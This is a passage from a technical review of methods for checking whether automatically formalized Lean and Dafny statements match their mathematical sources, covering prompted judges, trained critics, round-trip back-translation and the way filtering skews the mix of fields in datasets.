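Some newer systems score text against formula without training the scorer. *Sage* uses Qwen3.6-27B with a detailed rubric. The model rates each statement on seven scales, such as missing conditions, extra conditions and overall match, and accepts it only if every rating clears a fixed cutoff.

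Three Lean annotators scored 45 deliberately difficult statements, and the automatic verdict agreed with their majority on 71.1%. However, 30 of the 45 were unfaithful by design, so if the annotators' judgments matched that design, a scorer that rejected every statement would have reached 67% agreement. Results on larger sets are more informative. The scorer was 85.7% accurate on ConsistencyCheck, matching the best direct judge in *ReForm*, and 88.8% accurate on ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 labelled formalizations. Its specificity works out to 76% on ConsistencyCheck and 92% on ProofNetVerif.

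*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts a checker inside a system that trains models to solve mathematics problems without an answer key. A formalizer takes the model's most common answer and writes a Lean statement that this answer is right. The checker, QwQ-32B with a prompt, selects a version of the statement that matches the problem. The answer earns a positive reward only if a prover then proves that version.

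The checker's F1 on MATH-500 was 91.1%, but accepting every statement would have given an F1 of 89%. This is because 80% of the statements were faithful, as implied by the published precision, recall and accuracy. The checker's specificity was only about 47%. On ConsistencyCheck, its recall was 94% and its specificity about 54%.

In JURY-RL, a wrong statement that passes the checker does harm only if the prover can also prove it, so the proof acts as a second filter, though vacuous statements can still pass. A dataset builder who used the same checker without requiring proofs would keep about half of the errors.

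A prompted scorer has the advantage that anyone can read its criteria. *Sage* uses an existing prompt as its outside judge, and the prompt's examples favor statements that contain an explicit answer. When Sage's formalizer had no access to solutions, it wrote "there exists" instead of guessing the answer, and this accounted for 77% of the judge's rejections. A developer can correct such a preference by editing the prompt, whereas a trained classifier would learn it from its labels, and nobody could find it by reading the model's weights.

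### Locating the error

A developer can't tell from a score what to fix. Wang and colleagues trained FormalRx-8B, a model that outputs a verdict, an error category, the faulty piece of code and a corrected statement. Its 28 categories fall into three groups. Semantic errors, such as a swapped quantifier, change the mathematics, and constraint errors change where the statement applies. Implementation errors come from Lean's own rules, such as whole-number division. If an error fits several categories, it gets the one that ranks highest in a fixed priority order.

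To make the training data, Wang and colleagues started with 17,825 faithful pairs and had Claude Sonnet 4 plant errors in them. Of about 70,000 edited statements, 56,673 compiled. A second model checked the error categories, and the 52,521 statements that passed went into the dataset. On a held-out part of this dataset, the trained model scored an F1 of 0.88 for the verdict and 0.71 for the error category. It located the error correctly 75% of the time and repaired it 73% of the time.

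About three quarters of the pairs in the dataset are unfaithful, so the verdict score should be compared with that of a model that flags every pair. Such a model would have an F1 of about 0.85 if the test set has the same mix and unfaithful pairs count as the positives. The location and correction scores are more impressive, because guessing would rarely produce the right location or correction.

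In research mathematics, the difficulty is often finding the definitions that determine what a theorem means. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects every project definition a theorem's statement depends on, leaving out proofs and stopping at Mathlib. A prompted model then checks the theorem for six kinds of discrepancy. It must support its verdict with quotations, and a program confirms that the quoted passages exist.

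One of their cases comes from OpenAI's mathematics papers. The paper claims that a certain two-dimensional geometric object exists, but the main Lean theorem is only this line:

```
theorem main : MainStatement
```

`MainStatement` is the claim that a finite complex with certain properties exists, and none of the definitions beneath it requires the complex to be two-dimensional. OpenAI discloses this omission in its notes. But an AI reviewer with access to the whole project reported that the statement matched the paper. MechAlign's tool narrowed the search from 4,550 declarations to 24.

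A round trip needs the same preparation, because a back-translator given only `MainStatement` has nothing to translate, and one given the entire project may miss the relevant definition. Shen and colleagues have reviewed 201 main results from OpenAI's projects, but they haven't finished the human labelling, so the method has no accuracy figures yet.

### Editing or meaning

Planted errors make training data easy to produce, but a classifier trained on them can learn to recognize edits. An unused variable, an odd order of assumptions or a constant that doesn't suit the problem may reveal an edit. The control rewrites in the claimcheck experiment penalize this shortcut.

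FormalAlign's test data shows how this can happen. One problem asks for the volume of a cone with a base area of 30 and a height of 6.5. To create a mismatch, Lu and colleagues added a variable, `x`:

```
theorem cone_volume (b h v x : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 0 < b ∧ 0 < h ∧ 0 < v)
    (h₁ : v = 1 / 3 * (b * h))
    (h₂ : b = 30) (h₃ : h = 13 / 2) :
    v = 65 := by
  sorry
```

Nothing in the theorem uses `x`, so the edit doesn't change the theorem's meaning. A model still loses a point for correctly calling the statement faithful and gains one for detecting the edit. Some of the experts' apparent mistakes in the 80-pair comparison may have been correct answers to pairs like this.

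A classifier that relies on signs of editing could fail in either direction in a real pipeline, and its specificity on planted errors doesn't predict either failure. In a real pipeline, a formalizer writes all the statements, faithful and unfaithful, so none of them is an edited copy of a human original. The classifier may find no signs of editing and accept nearly everything, or it may reject nearly everything because the formalizer's style resembles the edited examples.

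Real errors also differ in kind from planted ones. As described earlier, even a general model not trained as a classifier caught far fewer real errors than planted ones. A trained classifier can do worse on real errors both because of this difference and because it has learned to spot edits.

Three tests can reveal the problem:

- **Remove the English.** Give the classifier the formal statement with a blank or unrelated source text. If it still separates the original statements from the edited ones, it is using signs in the formula.
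- **Rewrite faithful statements without changing their meaning**, as those controls do. If the classifier accepts 92% of the originals but only 35% of the rewrites, it is mostly detecting edits.
- **Test on natural errors** from the formalizer that will supply the dataset, with labels from people.

Developers can add the same rewrites to the training data, labelled faithful, so that editing no longer predicts the label. An even better option is to train on a formalizer's own output, with human labels for both the right and the wrong statements. CriticLean's 4,000 core pairs come closer to this, but the most common errors among the incorrect pairs are type and syntax errors, which the compile check already catches. A developer building a similar dataset should therefore label only statements that compile.

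### Comparison with the round trip

| | Round trip | FormalAlign-style score | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per statement | two or more | one, with no text to generate | one, usually with written reasoning |
| Data needed to build it | none | matched pairs | labelled or planted errors |
| Adjustable threshold | only if the judge gives a score | yes | by taking several verdicts and counting |
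| Explanation | the formula in English | none | a critique, or the location of the error |
| Main risk as a reward | leaks and silent repair | favors typical-looking Lean | repeats whatever the critic overlooks |

Every method still needs human labels to measure its accuracy.

The cost difference matters most when a pipeline generates many candidates. In Mei and Douglas's experiment, a round trip cost about 7 cents per statement. At that price, checking 200 attempts for each of 285,000 problems would cost up to $4 million. A small critic run on the developer's own hardware should cost far less, although writing out its reasoning makes it slower than a FormalAlign-style score.

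The round trip gives the most widely useful explanation, because even someone who can't read Lean can compare two English texts. A critique or a highlighted piece of code is more useful to a Lean expert, and a formalizer can use it to revise the statement. But a critique can be mistaken, and FormalRx's corrections were wrong about a quarter of the time.

Trained scorers may do worse on unfamiliar mathematics. FormalAlign's precision fell from 94% on statements close to its training data to 67% on miniF2F's test problems, and its recall fell from 86% to 63%. A round trip uses general models with much broader training, though a weak back-translator will also do poorly on unfamiliar definitions.

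Neither method is safe as a reward on its own. *Sage* shows that a pipeline can quickly adapt to its scorer, even without training. When a repair loop received only compiler errors, 74.7% of its statements compiled and passed the scorer. Adding the scorer's feedback raised this to 93.7%, but the share that compiled and passed the outside judge rose only from 75.0% to 77.3%. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the scorer. An advantage of a trained critic is that the developer can label the wrong statements that start to pass and train the critic on them.

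### One check or both

Suppose 600 of 1,000 compiling statements are faithful. The round trip and the critic each accept 88% of the faithful statements. The round trip rejects 85% of the unfaithful ones, and the critic rejects 82%. The 82% is close to the estimate for the trained Qwen3-32B, and the other numbers are invented.

| Rule | Faithful statements kept | Wrong statements kept | Precision |
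|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Round trip alone | 528 | 60 | 90% |
| Critic alone | 528 | 72 | 88% |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 465 | 11 | 98% |
| Both must accept, partly shared errors | 491 | 30 | 94% |

The third row multiplies the rates, so the critic accepts 18% of the 60 errors that the round trip missed. In the fourth row, it accepts half of those errors and 93% of the faithful statements that passed the round trip. If the critic accepted all 60 errors, it would not improve precision.

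Some overlap is inevitable, because neither check can verify an answer that the source doesn't give. *Sage* reports that one formalizer, working without solutions, put guessed answers into 158 statements that compiled, and 73 of those answers were false.

In general, let r₁ and s₁ be the recall and specificity of the first check. Let r₂ and s₂ be those of the second check, *measured only on statements that passed the first*. Then

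precision = p·r₁·r₂ / (p·r₁·r₂ + (1 − p)(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)),

where p is the share of statements that are faithful before either check. The fourth row follows from p = 0.6, r₁ = 0.88, r₂ = 0.93, s₁ = 0.85 and s₂ = 0.5. Published scores can't supply r₂ and s₂, because they describe a check that runs alone.

The same statements survive in either order, but the cost differs. If the critic costs 0.2 cents per statement and the round trip 7 cents, filtering the 1,000 statements costs about $44 with the critic first and $71 with the round trip first.

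The round trip alone is better for a small dataset, for a subject with no labelled examples, or when the reviewers don't read Lean. A critic alone makes sense when the volume is too high for anything else, as in reinforcement learning, and the developer has a few thousand labelled examples from the same formalizer. Using both is worthwhile for a final dataset, where losing some faithful statements does less harm than keeping wrong ones.

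Before training a critic, the developer should try a strong general model as a direct judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than every critic that Peng and colleagues trained, and stronger models have appeared since. If the general model is accurate enough but too expensive to run on every candidate, its judgments can help train a cheaper critic, though the critic will also learn the general model's mistakes.

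## What the filter throws away

A round-trip check changes the mix of a dataset as well as its error rate. Let f(x) be the share of type x among the faithful candidates, where a type is a combination of field, length, style and difficulty, and let r(x) be the check's recall on that type. Among the faithful statements that the check keeps, the share of type x is

k(x) = f(x)·r(x) / Σ f(y)·r(y),

summed over all types y. If recall is the same for every type, the mix stays the same. If recall is 90% in algebra and 45% in calculus, the ratio of algebra to calculus doubles. Recall tends to be highest when the formal statement, read aloud, sounds like its source, so the kept set contains too many statements of that kind.

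### Which faithful statements fail

A strict judge may reject a faithful statement for including a condition that the textbook leaves unstated, as mathematical prose normally does. Gao and colleagues made the English in Herald's training data more natural partly by dropping conditions that readers take for granted and by replacing descriptions with abstract terms, such as "A is non-degenerate" for "there exists a matrix B such that AB = BA = I". Both changes keep the meaning but make the English less like a literal reading of the formula.

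The filter can also wrongly reject unfamiliar theorems. In the earlier example from topology, Herald's check rejected a correct Lean statement because the back-translator wrote the better-known converse. An exercise asking for the converse would probably have passed, so this kind of mistake removes the less familiar of two related theorems. Gao and colleagues give only this one example because it was impractical to search for others among up to 128 attempts per exercise, so their audit does not estimate recall.

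Shebzukhov suggests that number theory and algebra do well because their notation is compact and translates back unambiguously. Calculus and analysis need limits and ε–δ definitions, which make the Lean longer and the back-translation less reliable.

### How much acceptance varies

The direct judges in the FormaRL experiment had a recall of 84–89% on miniF2F and 73–79% on ProofNet. Most other studies report only acceptance rates, which also depend on how often the formalizer is right. These vary much more. The table gives Gao and colleagues' pass rates, again with 128 attempts per text:

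| Source texts | Herald | InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| miniF2F test problems | 96.7% | 73.0% |
| Theorems from advanced textbooks | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| College mathematics from the web | 16.0% | 6.5% |

In *FormalMATH*, Yu and colleagues report that several models unanimously accepted formal statements for around 30% of the high-school competition problems, but for only 4.63% of the problems from HardMath, an applied mathematics collection. Requiring unanimity widens such gaps. If three independent judges each accept 90% of the faithful statements in one field and 60% in another, all three will accept about 73% in the first field and 22% in the second.

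Round-trip similarity varied by field for Shebzukhov's reward-trained model. On the held-out problems, the mean similarity between source and back-translation was 0.722 in number theory, 0.639 in geometry and 0.516 in calculus. On PutnamBench, it was 0.641 in abstract algebra and 0.493 in analysis. A filter with a single cutoff of 0.6 would probably keep most of the number theory and reject most of the calculus. Nobody checked whether the calculus statements were faithful, so some of those rejections might be correct.

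The choice of proof assistant matters too. In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) had five models formalize 100 miniF2F problems in four proof assistants, translate the results into English and formalize the translations again. The table shows how often the formal versions compiled, based on 454 to 493 outputs per proof assistant.

| Proof assistant | First version compiles | Second version compiles | Both compile |
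|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HOL Light | 31.3% | 32.4% | 103 |
| Rocq | 32.7% | 31.7% | 101 |
| Lean 4 | 10.8% | 11.4% | 36 |
| Isabelle | 8.6% | 4.3% | 10 |

The experiment didn't test whether the English texts agreed, so these figures don't measure faithfulness. But the problems were the same in all four languages, so the mathematics can't explain the differences. A developer who pooled the surviving statements would have ten times as many in HOL Light as in Isabelle.

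### Fields that never reach the check

Developers often exclude whole fields before running the filter. Xie and colleagues began *FMC* with 6,980 olympiad problems. In early trials, the defective angle-bisector statement described earlier passed both the compile check and the round trip.

The check couldn't be trusted to reject bad geometry statements (a failure of specificity, not recall), so Xie and colleagues dropped the whole field. After they also split multi-part problems, 4,798 remained. Of these, 4,481 compiled and 3,922 passed the round trip.

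Excluding geometry problems was reasonable, but it probably removed far more problems than the filter did. In what appears to be the team's random sample of 100 problems, 43 were about geometry, which suggests about 3,000 in the full collection. The compile check and the round trip together removed 876. The published success rate of 81.74% leaves out the geometry problems.

People formalize little geometry too. *Sage* divides 398 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad into 223 with a human-verified Lean version and 175 that nobody has formalized in Lean 4. Its percentages for each field imply these counts:

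| Field | Formalized | Not formalized | Share formalized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number theory | 74 | 5 | 94% |
| Algebra | 75 | 6 | 93% |
| Combinatorics | 59 | 43 | 58% |
| Geometry | 15 | 121 | 11% |

Formalizers are trained on collections like this, which contain few examples of geometry, so they probably translate it badly. The next automatically built dataset may then exclude geometry again.

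In Lean Workbook, 46,847 of the 57,231 accepted problems (82%) have the tag "inequality", while 1,061 have "calculus" and 893 "combinatorics". A problem can have several tags, and some are wrong. For example, Ying and colleagues noticed that their tagging model often labelled inequalities as number theory. Some of the imbalance predates the filter, since the forum posts were already mostly algebra and the team selected eight tags before formalizing anything. The paper gives tag counts only for the accepted problems, so readers can't work out what share of each topic was accepted.

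FineLeanCorpus, which used a trained critic instead of a round trip, has a broader mix of topics. *CriticLean* lists the 50 most common, with counts that add up to about 406,000. The published corpus has only 285,957 statements, so it is safest to use shares of the listed total. Algebra accounts for 52%, number theory 19%, calculus 16%, and geometry and combinatorics about 5% each. Inequalities make up 19%. The broader mix may come from the sources, because the team combined a dozen collections, although 70% of the statements come from the same forum as Lean Workbook.

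### What the imbalance does to trained models

Provers do better in some areas of mathematics than in others, in a pattern that resembles their training data. Yu and colleagues found that the provers they tested did well in algebra and poorly in calculus. In *MathAdv* (2026), Goedel-Prover-V2 was strongest in number theory and linear algebra, and every system tested scored 0% on topology. The paper suggests that the mix of training data and the coverage of formal libraries may both be responsible, but it tests neither explanation. The systems tested on topology included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the general-purpose model GPT-5.4, so narrow training on competition problems is less likely to be the whole explanation.

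*EvolProver* (2025) describes an attempt to correct the imbalance. Its starting data was mostly algebra and contained no calculus, so the team had a model rewrite formal problems into other fields. The resulting prover solved 141 of 235 algebra problems, compared with 121 for the base version. Algebra was already the largest field, so at least some of the improvement must come from something other than the rebalancing, such as more data or harder problems.

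An ablation by Gao and colleagues shows that the mix of training data can affect a formalizer's pass rate even when the amount of data is the same. They compared two training sets of 435,000 pairs. The first had equal parts of original Mathlib statements, statements taken from steps inside proofs, and statements with reworded English. The second replaced the reworded statements with more statements from proof steps. The pass rate on ProofNet was 68.3% with the first set and 74.7% with the second. But these scores come from a round-trip check, so the second model may partly have learned to write statements that are easier to translate back.

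Filtering doesn't always hurt overall performance. For *StepFun-Formalizer*, a compile check, a majority vote and a model judge reduced about 256,000 problems to 183,000. Skipping the model judge left more training data but gave comparable performance. An average score could still hide a loss in a small field. In the same paper, majority voting raised the accuracy of Kimina-Autoformalizer from 35.1% to 45.9% on a broad benchmark but only from 2.6% to 3.0% on combinatorics. The paper's strict equivalence test may contribute to that gap, because combinatorics problems often have several very different formal versions.

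No published study appears to have trained the same model on a filtered dataset with and without its original mix restored, so the harm from a filter's selection is plausible but unmeasured.

### Contracts the check may lose

The main round-trip experiments on verified code (Clover, claimcheck and Monty) don't appear to report acceptance by contract length or clause type, so the following predictions come from how the check works, not from measurements.

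Long contracts should fail more often, as long exam problems do, because every clause has to survive translation.

*Frame conditions*, which state what a method must leave unchanged, are probably at greater risk. Suppose the request is "Set element k of the array to v":

```
method Put(a: array<int>, k: nat, v: int)
  requires k < a.Length
  modifies a
  ensures a[k] == v
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && i != k
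    ==> a[i] == old(a[i])
```

The `modifies` line allows the method to change the array, and the last clause requires every other element to stay the same. Without that clause, a program could overwrite the whole array with v and still satisfy the contract. But the request doesn't mention the other elements, so a strict judge may treat the clause as an addition and reject the better specification. The weaker contract without the clause would pass because it reads more like the request.

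A *loop invariant* is a condition that holds before and after every pass through a loop. The verifier needs it for the proof, but the person requesting the program rarely mentions it. If the back-translator describes the whole file, the English will include many such conditions, and programs with complicated loops will fail the filter most often. An easy fix is to give the back-translator only the contract and the definitions it uses. The judge's list of acceptable differences should also include frame conditions, which require data the request doesn't mention to stay unchanged.

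### What reweighting can restore

A developer who knows the original mix of fields can give more weight to those the filter has thinned out. Suppose a source collection has 1,000 algebra problems and 1,000 calculus problems, with one compiling candidate for each. The formalizer is weaker in calculus, and the check's recall is lower there too. The check's specificity is 90% in both fields.

| | Algebra | Calculus |
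|---|---:|---:|
| Faithful candidates | 800 | 500 |
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| Faithful statements accepted | 720 | 200 |
| Unfaithful statements accepted | 20 | 50 |
| Total accepted | 740 | 250 |
| Weight that restores the original mix | 1.35 | 4 |

Before weighting, calculus makes up 25% of the dataset. Each accepted statement's weight is the number of source problems in its field divided by the number of accepted statements in that field, so the weighted total is 1,000 in each field.

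The errors get the same weights. A fifth of the accepted calculus statements are wrong, compared with 3% in algebra, so reweighting raises the overall error rate from 7% to 11%. It also makes the dataset less informative. If the weights are w₁, …, wₙ, the usual measure of effective size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which here is about 750, although the dataset has 990 statements. In training, the model sees each calculus statement about three times as often as each algebra statement, which makes memorization more likely.

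The more serious limit is that weighting by field doesn't correct for differences in recall within a field. Suppose half of the 500 faithful calculus candidates are short statements about derivatives and integrals, 80% of which pass, and the other half use ε–δ definitions and never pass. The average recall is 40%, as in the table, but all 200 faithful statements that pass are short. Weighting them by 4 restores calculus to its original share of the dataset but adds no ε–δ statements.

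Treating the two kinds as separate fields doesn't help, because the weight for a type with recall r(x) is proportional to 1 / r(x), which is undefined when recall is zero. Even at 2% recall, five statements would have to represent 250. The developer would need a different check or human-written examples.

### Measuring and reducing the losses

The source problems need field and difficulty labels before filtering starts. A person should check a sample of the labels, given the mistakes in Lean Workbook's tags. The developer can then publish the number of problems in each group at every stage, including any excluded at the start. Separate counts for the compile check are useful because that check can also skew the mix of problems. In *MathlibLemma*, 77.1% of the statements from foundational fields compiled, compared with 61.3% from abstract ones such as category theory.

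A low yield doesn't show whether the developer should improve the check or the formalizer. In the example, where the check is the problem, it accepts 25% of the calculus candidates. It would accept the same share if its recall were 90% and only 19% of the candidates were faithful, but then the formalizer would be the problem.

People can tell the two cases apart by checking a sample of the rejected statements. Of the 750 rejected calculus candidates, 300 (40%) are faithful in the first case and about 19 (2.5%) in the second, so a random sample of 50 would contain about 20 faithful statements in the first case and about one in the second. *MathlibLemma* describes a similar audit of 53 candidates that its judge rejected. Sampling should cover every field, since a single sample from the whole collection may contain very few statements from the rare fields.

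If the judge gives a score, each field can have its own cutoff. Suppose calculus has 500 faithful and 500 unfaithful statements, and a lower cutoff raises recall from 40% to 70% and lowers specificity from 90% to 80%. The check then accepts 350 faithful statements and 100 unfaithful ones. Precision falls only from 80% to 78%, while the number of faithful statements accepted rises by 75%. But if faithful and unfaithful statements in a field get similar scores, no cutoff will separate them.

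Setting these cutoffs requires labelled statements from each field, which should be the formalizer's own output. Guo and colleagues built their test of judges from eight fields with 100 statements each, so that common fields wouldn't dominate the result. With 100 faithful statements per field, the margin of error on recall is about 6 percentage points if recall is 90% and 10 if it is 50%.

People should review the rejected candidates in fields where the check still performs badly. *FormalMATH* paid $6.89 per statement for review. At that rate, reviewing all 750 rejected calculus candidates would cost about $5,200 and could recover 300 faithful statements, at about $17 each. These include the 250 with ε–δ definitions that reweighting could not restore.

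A benchmark needs fewer statements than a training set, so its developers can fix the number per field. For *MSC-180* (2025), a model judged whether 13,845 formal statements that compiled matched their textbook sources, and kept 6,071. People then chose three propositions from each of 60 fields of mathematics and verified or rebuilt the formal versions. A training set is too large for people to check in full, but a few dozen human-checked statements in each rare field would give the formalizer examples to learn from and let the developer test the next version of the filter.
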